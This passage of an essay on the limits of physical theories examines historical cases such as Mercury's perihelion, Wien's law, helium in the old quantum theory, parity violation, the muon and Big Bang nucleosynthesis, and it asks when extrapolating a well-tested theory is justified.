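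Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that it was moving 38 arcseconds a century faster than Newtonian gravity predicted. Simon Newcomb, with more observations, raised the excess to 43 in 1882. In his full accounting in 1895, he put the observed motion at 575.1 arcseconds a century and attributed 531.7 of it to the pull of the other planets.

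Unseen matter had worked as an explanation before, so Le Verrier proposed it again, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported that he had already seen a small dark disc cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses for decades. Two reported seeing it in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Newcomb considered the other candidate explanations and rejected them all. Many of the proposed masses would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, the Earth or Mars, and if the Sun were flattened enough to explain the effect, observers would have seen the flattening.

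It is easy to think now that Mercury's discrepancy must have looked more serious than that of Uranus. It was actually much smaller, and it belonged to a long list of similar cases:

| Discrepancy | Size | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Position of Uranus | 120 arcseconds by the mid-1840s | The list of planets |
| Perihelion of Mercury | 43 arcseconds a century | Newton's theory |
| Position of the Moon | Up to 15 arcseconds | The assumption that the Earth turns at a steady rate |
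| Points where Venus's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's | 3 times Newcomb's probable error | Probably the older observations, or Newcomb's calculation |

The Moon's case took longer to settle than Mercury's. Ernest Brown's lunar theory of 1919 contained more than 1,400 terms calculated from gravity, but it still needed another term, with no physical basis, to match the observations. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found the same slow fluctuation in the motions of Mercury, Venus and the Sun, in proportion to the speed of each. The cause was the uneven rotation of the Earth, which astronomers had been using as their clock. In the 1910s the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys cited the Venus discrepancy as evidence against general relativity, because the theory did not explain it. The discrepancy vanished in the 1950s when R. L. Duncombe redid the calculation.

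Smith cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that none of these anomalies stood out as the important one. Thomas Kuhn argued more generally in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists differ over whether a problem is a puzzle to solve within a theory or evidence against it. One of his examples is Einstein, who saw counterexamples where Lorentz and others had seen puzzles.

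Mercury eventually stood apart because every repair failed. In 1894 Asaph Hall noticed that the 43 arcseconds would follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. Newcomb built this exponent into his tables for all four inner planets. But by 1903 Brown's work on the Moon had limited any change in the exponent to about a quarter of what Hall had proposed. No plausible source for the 43 arcseconds remained within Newton's theory.

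Einstein got the figure from general relativity in November 1915. (An earlier version of his theory had given 18.) For a small body orbiting the Sun, the equation of the orbit is, to a good approximation,

$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2}+u=\frac{GM}{h^2}+\frac{3GM}{c^2}u^2$$

where $u$ is 1 divided by the distance $r$ from the Sun, $\varphi$ is the angle around the orbit, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $h$ is the angular momentum per unit of the orbiting body's mass and $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's equation is the same without the last term. Compared with the $u$ on the left, that term has a relative size of $3GM/rc^2$, which is about 8 parts in 100 million for Mercury. It turns the orbit by a tenth of an arcsecond each time round, and Mercury goes round 415 times in a century.

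Hall's exponent and Einstein's term give the same correction for Mercury but different ones for the other planets. Newcomb's version of Hall's correction adds 17 arcseconds a century for Venus and 5.6 for Mars, while general relativity adds 8.6 and 1.35. Newcomb's data on those planets were too rough to show the difference, but later measurements have supported Einstein.

The failure was tiny in the solar system because the ratio $GM/rc^2$ is tiny there. At the surface of a neutron star, the extra term would be about half as large as the one beside it. Smith calls the evidence for Newton's theory "parochial" because all of it came from a weak and almost unchanging gravitational field. The people gathering it had no way to know that this was a special case. The speed of light does not appear in Newton's law, so nobody had a reason to rank the planets by $GM/rc^2$. Newton allowed that later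 phenomena might make his results more exact or reveal exceptions, but this caution, though sensible, was too general to show where to look.

### Wien's law and the far infrared

The second case has a cleaner boundary. A heated cavity with a small hole in it gives out radiation whose spectrum depends only on the temperature. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for this spectrum. In modern notation, his law and the one that Max Planck put in its place in 1900 give the energy per unit volume and frequency as

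$$u_W=\frac{8\pi h\nu^3}{c^3}\,e^{-x},\qquad u_P=\frac{8\pi h\nu^3}{c^3}\,\frac{1}{e^{x}-1},\qquad x=\frac{h\nu}{kT}$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency, $T$ the absolute temperature, $h$ is now Planck's constant and $k$ Boltzmann's. Everything in front cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{u_W}{u_P}=e^{-x}(e^{x}-1)=1-e^{-x}$$

So the error in Wien's law depends only on $x$. The law is almost perfect when $x$ is large, but as $x$ approaches zero it predicts only a tiny fraction of the actual radiation.

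The Rayleigh–Jeans law of classical physics, $8\pi\nu^2kT/c^3$, fails at high frequencies. Rivadulla (2007), in *Restricciones sin refutaciones de dominios de teorías físicas*, traces it to a theorem of classical statistical mechanics that gives every mode of vibration the same average energy. The number of modes grows without limit as the frequency rises, so the total energy is infinite. The ratio of the Rayleigh–Jeans law to Planck's law is $(e^x-1)/x$, where $x = h\nu/kT$.

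| $x$ | Wien's law | Rayleigh–Jeans law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% low | 2,200 times the true value |
| 5 | 0.7% low | 29 times the true value |
| 1 | 37% low | 72% high |
| 0.1 | 90% low | 5% high |

For a wavelength $\lambda$ in micrometres and a temperature in kelvins, $x$ is about $14{,}400/\lambda T$. At 2 micrometres and 1,500 kelvins, $x$ is 4.8 and Wien's law is off by less than 1%, which was hard to detect in the 1890s. Friedrich Paschen's measurements at wavelengths of a few micrometres seemed to confirm the law. In 1899 Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, in Berlin, reported small deviations that grew with wavelength and temperature, while Paschen's new results still agreed with Wien. For some months it was unclear whether the law was wrong or one of the experiments had faulty apparatus.

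Measurements at longer wavelengths settled the question. Early in 1900 Lummer and Pringsheim reached 12 to 18 micrometres. At 18 micrometres and 1,650 kelvins, $x$ is 0.48 and Wien's law should be about 62% low. That autumn Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum used crystals of fluorspar and rock salt, which strongly reflect only certain long wavelengths. With rock salt they measured radiation at 51 micrometres from sources at up to about 1,500 °C. At the highest temperature, $x$ is 0.16 and the law is 85% too low. The law also gives the wrong trend. As $T$ rises, $e^{-x}$ approaches 1, so by Wien's law the radiation at a fixed wavelength should level off, but Rubens and Kurlbaum found that it kept rising in proportion to the temperature. Rubens told Planck about this in early October, and Planck presented his new formula on 19 October.

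The accuracy of Wien's law depends on $x$, which combines wavelength and temperature, two quantities that experimenters controlled separately. Suppose somebody had measured at 1 micrometre up to 1,600 kelvins, and at 400 kelvins out to 8 micrometres. They could fairly say that they had covered wavelengths from 1 to 8 micrometres and temperatures up to 1,600 kelvins, but they would never have tested an $x$ below 4.5. At 8 micrometres and 1,600 kelvins together, $x$ is 1.1 and Wien's law is about a third too low. Experimenters can therefore test each quantity across its whole range and still miss the combinations where a law fails.

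Planck had been more confident than most. In 1899 he believed he had derived Wien's law from the second law of thermodynamics, and wrote that its limits, if it had any, would be those of the second law itself. But his derivation depended on an expression for entropy that the second law permits but does not require. In June 1900, before Rubens and Kurlbaum had done their work, Lord Rayleigh wrote that he found it hard to accept that radiation at a given wavelength should stop increasing as the source gets hotter. He suggested that the predicted levelling-off would show at 60 micrometres and above 1,000 kelvins. He objected to what the formula predicted at an extreme, though he had no data that contradicted it.

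### One electron and two

In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the spectrum of hydrogen by allowing its single electron only certain orbits. Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and the effects of relativity in 1916. To a very good approximation, his energies are

$$E_{n,k}=-\frac{13.6\ \text{eV}}{n^2}\left[1+\frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\left(\frac{n}{k}-\frac{3}{4}\right)\right]$$

where eV stands for electronvolt, a unit of energy suited to atoms, $\alpha$ is about 1/137, $n$ numbers the orbits by size, and $k$, which runs from 1 to $n$, describes how elongated they are. For $n=2$ there are two values of $k$ and so two slightly different energies. Their separation is 0.000045 eV in a total of 3.4, or one part in 75,000. This splitting of the levels is called fine structure. Paschen confirmed the pattern in 1916 in ionised helium, where it is sixteen times larger.

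In 1928 Paul Dirac published a relativistic quantum equation for the electron, and later that year Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved it for hydrogen and got exactly Sommerfeld's full formula. By then physicists had given up the orbits altogether. Sommerfeld had left out both the spin of the electron and its wavelike behaviour, and the two omissions happen to cancel in the energies of hydrogen. (A further shift, which neither theory contains, came to light only in 1947.)

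Helium has two electrons, and the obvious test was to predict the energy needed to remove one of them. Bohr had already tried this in 1913, with the electrons on opposite sides of a single circular orbit. John Van Vleck and Hendrik Kramers later worked through a more promising arrangement, with the two orbits in planes at an angle to each other.

| | Energy to remove one electron from helium |
|---|---|
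| Bohr (1913), both electrons on one circle | 28.9 eV |
| Van Vleck (1922) and Kramers (1923), tilted orbits | about 20.7 eV |
| Measured | 24.6 eV |

The old quantum theory accurately predicted hydrogen's spectrum but failed for helium. Niels Bohr's 1913 model made the energy needed to remove one electron from a helium atom 18% too high, and Hendrik Kramers's 1923 model made it 16% too low. Also in 1923, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg applied the theory to helium atoms with one electron in a higher orbit and found that no choice of its quantum rules gave the right spectrum. In 1929, quantum mechanics gave the removal energy to within about 0.1%.

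The idea of distance from the tested regime is unhelpful here. Ionised helium has twice the nuclear charge of hydrogen, yet Bohr's theory gave the correct energy for removing its one electron, 54.4 eV. The theory failed for neutral helium, which has the same nucleus and one more electron. Before the calculations, it would have been hard to say why one of these changes took the theory further from its tested regime than the other.

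In 1917 Einstein warned that Sommerfeld's rules apply only when the motion has a certain regularity, and that the motion of three bodies attracting or repelling one another generally lacks it. A helium atom has three such bodies, a nucleus and two electrons. Very few physicists took notice. Most seem to have expected that somebody would find the right arrangement of orbits.

### Left and right

The last case is the conservation of parity, a symmetry under which the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. Physicists had long assumed that it held, and evidence from atomic spectra and nuclear reactions strongly supported it. By the 1950s, they routinely used it to work out which processes could occur.

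Then two particles turned up, known as theta and tau, with the same mass and lifetime. One decayed into two pions and the other into three. If parity was conserved, their different decays meant they could not be the same particle. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang asked how good the evidence for parity conservation was. It was excellent for the electromagnetic force and for the strong force that binds nuclei, but they found none for the weak interactions, which cause these decays and also the beta decay of radioactive nuclei. They described parity conservation in weak interactions as an extrapolated hypothesis.

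This surprised people, because physicists had been studying beta decay for decades. The trouble was in what they had measured. If a nucleus has a spin, the rate at which it emits electrons at an angle $\theta$ to the spin can take the form

$$W(\theta)\propto 1+A\,P\,\frac{v}{c}\cos\theta$$

where $v$ is the electron's speed, $P$ is how well the nuclei in the sample line up, and $A$ is a constant. A mirror held at right angles to the spin leaves the rotation unchanged and reverses the electron's direction along the axis. Mirror symmetry therefore requires $A=0$. But in an ordinary sample the nuclei point in all directions, $P$ is zero and the whole term disappears. Theories with $A=0$ and with $A=-1$ were tied rivals for these experiments, so another thousand of the same sort would have left the odds between them exactly where they were.

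Chien-Shiung Wu, working with Ernest Ambler and others at the US National Bureau of Standards, made $P$ large. They put a thin layer of radioactive cobalt-60 on a crystal, cooled it to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the nuclei with a magnetic field. More electrons came out against the direction of the spin than along it. The difference reversed when they reversed the field, and faded within minutes as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. They announced the result in January 1957. Later work showed that $A$ for cobalt-60 is close to −1, so the violation is about as large as it could be.

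Wolfgang Pauli, one of the best theorists of the century, had been willing to bet heavily against parity violation. But Edward Purcell and Norman Ramsey had already argued in 1950 that parity conservation needed experimental tests. An odd result from a 1928 experiment on scattered beta rays, which hardly anyone followed up, may have been an early sign of the violation.

### How much warning there was

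The accuracy of these theories where people had tested them did not indicate how badly they would fail elsewhere. Sommerfeld's formula correctly gave a splitting of one part in 75,000 in hydrogen, but the same theory was off by 16% for helium. Newton's theory first failed by less than a ten-millionth of Mercury's motion. Parity conservation was well supported for the electromagnetic and strong forces, but about as wrong as possible for the weak force. This supports the argument from theoretical limits, because people tend to treat ten correct decimal places as a reason to trust a theory in general.

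Physicists have sometimes, but not always, identified a theory's weak spot before the decisive result. Rayleigh did so by examining the extremes of a formula, Einstein by examining a condition that a method required, and Lee and Yang by examining the list of what people had measured. But nobody before Einstein seems to have identified the weak spot in Newton's theory.

But good warnings are easy to find in hindsight. The people who suspected that the inverse-square law failed beyond Saturn gave an equally specific warning. So did Alexis Clairaut in the 1740s. His calculation gave only half of the observed motion of the Moon's apogee, the far point of its orbit, so he proposed adding a term in $1/r^4$ to the law of gravity. In 1749 he discovered that he had left out part of the calculation and that the law needed no change. Anyone who had believed every such warning would have abandoned Newton's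 theory several times before 1859.

Of the three successful methods, Lee and Yang's seems the most generally useful. It requires checking carefully which rival theories the existing measurements could distinguish, but no insight into the true theory. It would have worked for Wien's law as well, because the untested range could already be identified. It would have worked less well for gravity, where the relevant quantity depended on an idea nobody had yet had.

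Step 3 of the argument is the claim that past theories with similar success failed outside their tested regimes. It is therefore true of some very good theories, but these cases were chosen because the theories failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### What the failures left standing

Furnace operators who judge temperature from red light still use Wien's law. At a wavelength of 0.65 micrometres and 1,500 kelvins, $x$ is about 15, and the error is less than one part in a million. The error stays below 1% whenever $x$ is above 4.6. We can calculate this range from Planck's law, so Wien's law is now more trustworthy within it than it was in 1898, when its limits were unknown.

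Rohrlich and Hardin have this situation in mind when they say that an established theory's validity limits protect it from its successors. They add that these limits give a quantitative meaning to the claim that such a theory is approximately true. In their view, knowledge accumulates, and each theory keeps its own level of description. They use this view to defend scientific realism against the philosopher Larry Laudan, who had drawn the opposite lesson from the history of discarded theories. In a Physics Today article, *Should scientists think harder about explaining the concept theory*, the physicist Charles Misner similarly regards theories whose validity has been certified by better theories as the most important kind.

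Using Planck's law to calculate the limits of Wien's law is less circular than it sounds. Planck's law only has to be accurate over the range of $x$ where the two are compared, not the final truth about radiation, and experimenters checked it in that range. In parts of the range where nobody has measured, though, the calculated limits depend on extrapolating Planck's law.

Heisenberg held that some theories, including Newton's mechanics, are "closed". Their concepts fit together so tightly that no small change can improve them, and their laws will always hold wherever those concepts apply. *Open or Closed?* (Bokulich, 2004) describes his long debate with Dirac, who thought that every theory in physics remains open to revision. The history of Mercury gives Heisenberg some support. Hall's small change to the exponent was the kind of repair Heisenberg thought impossible, and it failed, while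 Einstein succeeded by replacing the concepts of space and time. But the Moon's orbit ruled out Hall's exponent, rather than anything about the concepts themselves. If the Moon's apogee had moved at the rate that Hall's exponent requires, a small repair might have been correct.

Heisenberg admitted that people can learn how far a closed theory's concepts apply only by trying them. If so, "Newton's laws hold wherever Newton's concepts apply" doesn't help anyone decide whether those concepts apply to a new case. *On the Philosophical Views of Werner Heisenberg* defends his position and treats being unfalsifiable as the mark of an established theory. That seems to me to defeat the purpose of having a theory, unless somebody can state where its concepts apply without relying on where it happens to succeed.

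Rivadulla draws a more modest conclusion from the same kind of failure. When physicists extend a theory and it fails, they keep the theory but restrict its domain. Classical statistical mechanics failed for radiation, but it still gives the Jeans mass, above which a cloud of gas will collapse to form a star. Rivadulla adds that nobody has any idea beforehand which applications will work, and infers that theories are only tools for prediction. Rayleigh's warning and Lee and Yang's suggest that this overstates our ignorance. In one of Rivadulla's examples, the error was also in an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory. Kelvin and Helmholtz supposed that the Sun shines by slowly contracting under gravity, which made their estimate of its age far too low. Newton's theory was accurate enough for that calculation, but they wrongly assumed that the Sun had no other source of energy.

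### Discoveries that outlived the theory

Smith instead looks for what survived among the discoveries astronomers made using Newton's theory. Neptune still explains the drift of Uranus. Laplace showed in 1785 that the shapes and positions of Jupiter's and Saturn's orbits cause the two planets to speed up and slow down over a cycle of nearly 900 years, which shifts Saturn by up to a degree. General relativity changed the account of what gravity is, but it did not change these findings.

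The 43 arcseconds depend on Newton's theory, because they are the difference between the observed 575.1 arcseconds and the 531.7 calculated from Newton's law. Einstein could still use this difference to test a rival theory because his equations reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak and steady, so the 531.7 hardly changes. Smith compares this with the chemist Henri Victor Regnault, who used a thermometer that relied on the ideal gas law to measure how far real gases depart from that law.

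If Newton's law is right and a calculation from it disagrees with an observation, something in the world must account for the discrepancy. A formula that merely fitted the data could not have been used to find such things, because a discrepancy might only mean that the wrong formula was chosen. As astronomers traced smaller and smaller discrepancies to physical causes, it became less likely that the law was only a convenient summary of the data. Smith therefore thinks the evidence was far stronger than a list of correct predictions would suggest, even though it could not rule out general relativity.

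Einstein deliberately looked for a theory that would agree with Newton's in weak fields, but nothing guaranteed that he would find one that also gave the 43 arcseconds. Smith expects later physicists to try equally hard to preserve the old findings, but says he cannot see how any evidence could guarantee that they will succeed.

### Kuhn's objection

If theories are safe inside their limits and unreliable outside them, it may seem that scientists should use each theory only in the conditions in which they have tested it. In *Can good theories be falsified?*, Neumaier comes close to this view. He treats a theory's limits as part of the theory as physicists teach and apply it, and holds that we can be reasonably sure of a theory in the domain where we have enough data, but never outside it.

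Kuhn granted that the policy of relying on a theory only where it has already been checked is logically faultless, but he had two objections to it. First, it protects too many theories. The phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance, also brought order to many facts, and would be equally safe from refutation if its supporters claimed only those facts. Second, the policy would end the research through which science develops, because scientists would have no guidance when an experiment enters a new area or reaches a new level of precision.

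Rohrlich and Hardin have a fair answer to the first objection. Their protection covers only theories with limits that can be stated, such as $x$ above 4.6 for 1% accuracy, and phlogiston theory never had comparable limits. As with the pendulum formula, though, they can usually give this answer only after a better theory has supplied the limits.

The second objection fits the history of gravity well, because in two cases astronomers learned something by treating Newton's law as exact where nobody had shown that it was. If Le Verrier and Adams had refused to apply the law beyond Saturn, they could not have used the drift of Uranus to work out where to look for Neptune. Newcomb could calculate the 43 arcseconds that Einstein later explained only because he trusted the law to a fraction of an arcsecond.

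Smith himself distinguishes treating a law as exact from being confident that it is. An astronomer can assume Newton's law to find out where it leads while thinking it may well fail. That astronomer's calculations would still have led Galle to Neptune and revealed Mercury's discrepancy. Kuhn would probably reply that nobody spends twenty years on 62,000 observations, as Newcomb and his colleagues did, for a theory they half expect to fail. He may be right about the psychology. But Le Verrier was as committed to Vulcan as he had been to Neptune. Commitment can help scientists work, but that is not evidence that their theory is accurate in new conditions.

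## Extrapolations that held, and distrust that was mistaken

Physicists have applied several theories far beyond the conditions in which they were first tested and found them accurate there. Quantum mechanics, for example, gave the right energy for helium, where Bohr and Sommerfeld's theory had failed. Physicists have also predicted that theories would fail, for reasons that seemed as good as Rayleigh's for doubting Wien's law, and been wrong.

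### Wigner's three examples

In the best-known collection of successful extrapolations, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Wigner (1960) argues that mathematical laws are often accurate far beyond what the original evidence could justify.

One of Wigner's examples is Newton's law of gravity. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a falling apple. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or about 0.0027, metres per second squared, and its orbit shows that it does. Wigner says that Newton could verify his law to about 4%, and that it has since proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent, which is at least 40,000 times better.

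Mercury's orbit is consistent with this figure, since Einstein's extra term for Mercury is about 8 parts in 100 million, roughly a twelfth of the error that Wigner allows. Newton's law was therefore 40,000 times more accurate than its data could show, but it still failed to predict Mercury's orbit exactly. Whether that success or that failure matters more depends on how much accuracy someone needs.

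Wigner's next example is helium. Heisenberg's 1925 rules made sense only for motion that repeats in certain regular ways. Born, Jordan and Heisenberg rewrote them using matrices, which are arrays of numbers with their own rules of multiplication, and tried them on a few idealised problems. Pauli then used the matrix version to get correct results for hydrogen. Wigner doesn't find this very surprising, because Heisenberg had drawn his rules from problems that included the old theory of hydrogen. But helium's two electrons don't move in the regular way the original rules required, so nobody could have built the answer for helium into the theory. By 1960, the calculated value of helium's lowest energy agreed with measurement to one part in ten million.

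The last example is the Lamb shift, a gap of about four millionths of an electronvolt between two energy levels of hydrogen that are equal according to Dirac's equation. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electrons and light, gives its size to better than one part in a thousand. According to Wigner, experiment's only direct contribution to this theory was to show that there was an effect to explain.

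The figure for gravity mostly reflects better measurements of weak fields, while the figure for helium reflects a move to a system where the original rules had no meaning. Helium is therefore stronger evidence against the argument from theoretical limits, although its figure comes from only one atom.

Wigner himself did not conclude that physicists can trust their theories everywhere. "Every empirical law has the disquieting quality that one does not know its limitations," he writes. He was also troubled by false theories that are very accurate. The free-electron theory wrongly treats the electrons in a solid as if they did not repel one another, yet it explains why an insulator can resist electric current $10^{26}$ times as strongly as a metal. Wigner says nobody had properly understood this from the more realistic theory. Physicists who knew slightly less than we do, he suggests, would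 think that theories like this had been proved, and we may be in the same position with our own.

This is mainly a worry about truth, but it also weakens any inference from accuracy to truth, and from truth to accuracy somewhere new.

### The particles that went through lead

In the early 1930s, most leading experts expected quantum electrodynamics to fail at high energies. They knew that its formula for the scattering of gamma rays by electrons was valid at around 1 MeV (a million electronvolts). *International scientific cooperation during the 1930s* (2013) describes this energy as characteristic of some particles from radioactive sources. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space and the debris of their collisions in the air, tested the theory at far higher energies. Oppenheimer (1944), in *Cosmic Rays*, wrote that even the least energetic cosmic ray carried about a thousand times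 the energy of the most energetic particles produced by laboratory machines.

Galison (1983), in *Part I. How Experiments End*, traces the physicists' doubts through their papers and letters. Walter Heitler had a specific reason to expect trouble. The electron has a "classical radius", $e^2/mc^2$, which is roughly the size at which the energy of its own electric field would account for its whole mass. A faster electron has a shorter wavelength. Once the wavelength is smaller than this radius, treating the electron as a point looks unsafe. Leaving out a factor of $2\pi$, the two lengths are equal when

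$$\frac{\hbar c}{E}=\frac{e^2}{mc^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\frac{\hbar c}{e^2}\,mc^2\approx 137\,mc^2\approx 70\ \text{MeV}$$

In 1934 Heitler and Hans Bethe calculated how quickly a fast electron should lose energy in matter. When it passes close to a nucleus it is deflected and gives off radiation. At high energies the average loss per unit of distance is

$$-\frac{dE}{dx}=N\,\frac{Z^2}{137}\left(\frac{e^2}{mc^2}\right)^2E\left(4\ln\frac{183}{Z^{1/3}}+\frac{2}{9}\right)$$

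where $N$ is the number of atoms per unit volume and $Z$ is the charge of the nucleus. Because the loss is proportional to $E$, the electron loses the same fraction of its energy in every centimetre. In lead, the formula leaves it with about a seventh of its energy after one centimetre and almost nothing after ten.

Cosmic-ray particles lost much less energy than the theory predicted. Bethe recalled in *My interest in the limits of quantum electrodynamics* that a centimetre of lead should definitely have slowed them down, but experiments showed otherwise. He and Heitler wrote that the energy loss they had calculated was far too large to reconcile with Carl Anderson's measurements. They took this as the first case in which quantum mechanics broke down outside the nucleus. At a conference in London that October, Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer reported strong evidence that the theory failed above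 100 MeV, and Bethe agreed.

This was reasonable, because Heitler had predicted trouble above about 70 MeV and the experimenters reported it at about 100 MeV. J. Robert Oppenheimer considered that the cosmic rays might contain some unknown component that matter absorbed less easily, but he too decided that the formulas were wrong. Niels Bohr saw signs of a fundamentally new aspect of electron theory. Galison finds that, for a time, everyone working on the problem chose to accept that the theory had broken down rather than propose a new kind of particle.

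The first clue came from cosmic-ray showers, in which many particles emerge together from a piece of lead. Most physicists had assumed that the showers were the new phenomenon and that the single particles going straight through were ordinary electrons. Anderson and Neddermeyer talked privately of "red" electrons, which lead stopped easily, and "green" ones, which it did not. In January 1936, Jabez Street and Edward Stevenson at Harvard reported that a particle from a shower had almost a 25% chance of starting another shower, compared with 0.2% for a cosmic-ray particle taken at random.

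J. F. Carlson and Oppenheimer then showed that quantum electrodynamics could explain the showers. A fast electron emits a high-energy photon, the photon turns into an electron and a positron, and these emit more photons. If the number of particles doubles with each step, there are about 30 after five steps. In lead each step takes about half a centimetre, so a shower of that size should peak at about 2.5 centimetres. Carlson and Oppenheimer found that this agreed well with observation. Homi Bhabha and Heitler published a similar theory around the same time. *Bhabha's Contributions to Elementary Particle Physics and Cosmic Rays Research (2009)* reports that their curves agreed well with the observed ones.

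Street's group had shown that some of the single particles passed through at least 45 centimetres of lead, but Carlson and Oppenheimer calculated that 20 centimetres should stop almost any electron. In 1937 Anderson and Neddermeyer measured how much energy particles lost in a centimetre of platinum, and found that particles in the same range of momentum fell into two separate groups. Street and Stevenson reached the same conclusion independently. The penetrating particles, now called muons, had the electron's charge but a mass between those of the electron and the proton.

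A muon is about 207 times as heavy as an electron. Bethe and Heitler's formula has the square of the mass in the denominator, so a muon should lose about 43,000 times less energy by radiation than an electron with the same energy. The theory that physicists had been ready to abandon therefore explained why the particles got through. They had applied it with the false auxiliary assumption that the particles were electrons. Mills (1948) called the verification of Bethe and Heitler's theory at high energies an important by-product of the muon's discovery.

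Heitler's reason for expecting a limit also had a flaw, which Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and E. J. Williams had pointed out as early as 1934. In the fast electron's rest frame, the nucleus rushes past, and its electric field resembles a brief pulse of light. The photons in the pulse that matter most have energies of around 1 MeV, even if the electron has thousands of MeV in the laboratory. The calculation therefore depends mainly on how electrons scatter light at energies where physicists had already tested the theory. A large extrapolation in laboratory energy required almost no extrapolation in the photon energies that mattered. Looking only at the electron's energy hid this good reason for confidence, much as looking at wavelength and temperature separately could hide a failure of Wien's law.

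Some of the distrust remained after the muon was discovered. Gross, in *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory*, describes a 1938 conference in Warsaw where a paper by Heisenberg still argued that quantum mechanics should break down at about the classical electron radius, partly because the theory gave an infinite value for the energy of an electron's own field. Gross is amazed at how ready the inventors of quantum mechanics were to give it up. The infinity was a real problem, which physicists learned to handle in the late 1940s, but it did not mean that the theory failed at that distance. Experiments have since found no sign that the electron has any size down to about $10^{-18}$ metres, nearly three thousand times smaller than Heisenberg's limit.

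In a later case, X-rays from lead and barium atoms in which a muon had replaced an electron seemed to disagree with quantum electrodynamics for about five years. Scott (1976), in *Muonic‐atom data dispel lingering doubts on QED*, reported that new measurements agreed with the theory.

### The first few minutes

In the late 1940s George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman applied laboratory nuclear physics and general relativity to a universe that had once been extremely hot and dense. In a passage from his 1977 book, reproduced in Goodreads' *The First Three Minutes Quotes*, Steven Weinberg explains how to infer this heat from the large amount of hydrogen that remains today. Without intense radiation in the first few minutes, nuclear reactions would have turned too much of the hydrogen into heavier elements. The expansion of the universe would have cooled that radiation to a few degrees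 above absolute zero, and it would now appear as radio noise from every direction.

A rough calculation gives the temperature. When the universe doubles in size, the temperature of the radiation halves and the density of matter falls to an eighth. Protons and neutrons start to combine in large numbers at about a billion kelvins, so

$$T_{\text{now}}\approx 10^9\ \text{K}\times\left(\frac{n_{\text{now}}}{n_{\text{then}}}\right)^{1/3}$$

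where $n$ is the number of protons and neutrons per cubic metre. A neutron had a fair chance of finding a partner in the few minutes available if $n_{\text{then}}$ was about $10^{23}$. Today's average is about one particle in four cubic metres. These numbers give about 14 kelvins. They are crude, but the cube root is forgiving, and a hundredfold error in either density changes the answer by less than a factor of five.

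In 1948, Alpher and Herman published an estimate of about 5 kelvins for the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, though the group's later estimates varied widely. In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported unexplained noise in a radio antenna, equivalent to about 3.5 kelvins. The modern value is 2.725 kelvins, and the radiation's spectrum follows Planck's law to within about 50 parts per million of its peak brightness.

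The amount of helium is a more exact prediction. While the universe was hot enough, protons and neutrons kept turning into one another, and the ratio of neutrons to protons was $e^{-Q/kT}$, where $Q$ is the difference in their masses, 1.29 MeV. About a second after the beginning, when $kT$ was roughly 0.7 MeV, these reactions became too slow to keep up with the expansion. That left one neutron for every six protons. Some neutrons then decayed, leaving one for every seven protons by the time nuclei could survive. Nearly all the remaining neutrons ended up in helium, which has two neutrons and two protons. So for every 2 neutrons and 14 protons, 4 of the 16 particles went into helium, which is 25% of the mass.

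Gamow had hoped to account for all the elements in this way, but the attempt failed. In a passage in Goodreads' *Dreams of a Final Theory Quotes*, Weinberg explains that no nucleus with five particles is stable, so adding particles one at a time gets no further than helium. In 1952 Edwin Salpeter found a way around this gap, but it works in stars.

Modern calculations also give the amounts of deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) and lithium. They need one number that nuclear physics doesn't supply, the ratio of ordinary matter to radiation. Cosmologists can get it from the pattern of slight temperature differences in the background radiation, and the predictions are then fixed:

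| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-4, share of ordinary matter by mass | 24.7% | About 24.5% |
| Deuterium atoms per million hydrogen atoms | About 25 | About 25 |
| Lithium-7 atoms per ten billion hydrogen atoms | About 5 | About 1.6 |

The lithium prediction is about three times too high. Astronomers measure lithium on the surfaces of very old stars and assume that the surfaces still contain the original amount. Probably the most popular explanation is that the stars may have destroyed some of it, but nobody has shown that they destroyed the amount needed to explain the difference. New laboratory measurements of the relevant nuclear reactions have not resolved the discrepancy. As with Uranus and Mercury, either an auxiliary assumption or the theory could be wrong, and we can't tell which from the size of the discrepancy.

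This extrapolates nuclear physics only a short way, because the particles had energies that laboratories can produce, and the main assumption is that the laws were the same nearly 14 billion years ago. The extrapolation of general relativity was enormous. In 1948 the evidence for the theory came mainly from the solar system, and Gamow's group used the theory to calculate how quickly the whole universe expanded. If the expansion had been 10% faster, more neutrons would have survived and helium would make up about 26.3% of the mass, which the measurements rule out.

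Weinberg thought physicists should have looked for the background radiation earlier, and that they hadn't because they didn't take their own theories seriously enough. In a passage on Quotewise, he says the most important effect of its discovery in 1965 was to force physicists to take the idea of an early universe seriously.

His remark is good advice about what to investigate. Someone who gave Alpher and Herman only a one in ten chance of being right could still reasonably have pointed an antenna at the sky in 1950, because little would have been lost if the search failed. The history shows that dismissing an extrapolation can mean missing a discovery. It gives much less reason to rely on an extrapolation before anyone has checked it. Anyone who relied on Gamow's account of the heavy elements, for example, would have been wrong.

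### What physicists assume

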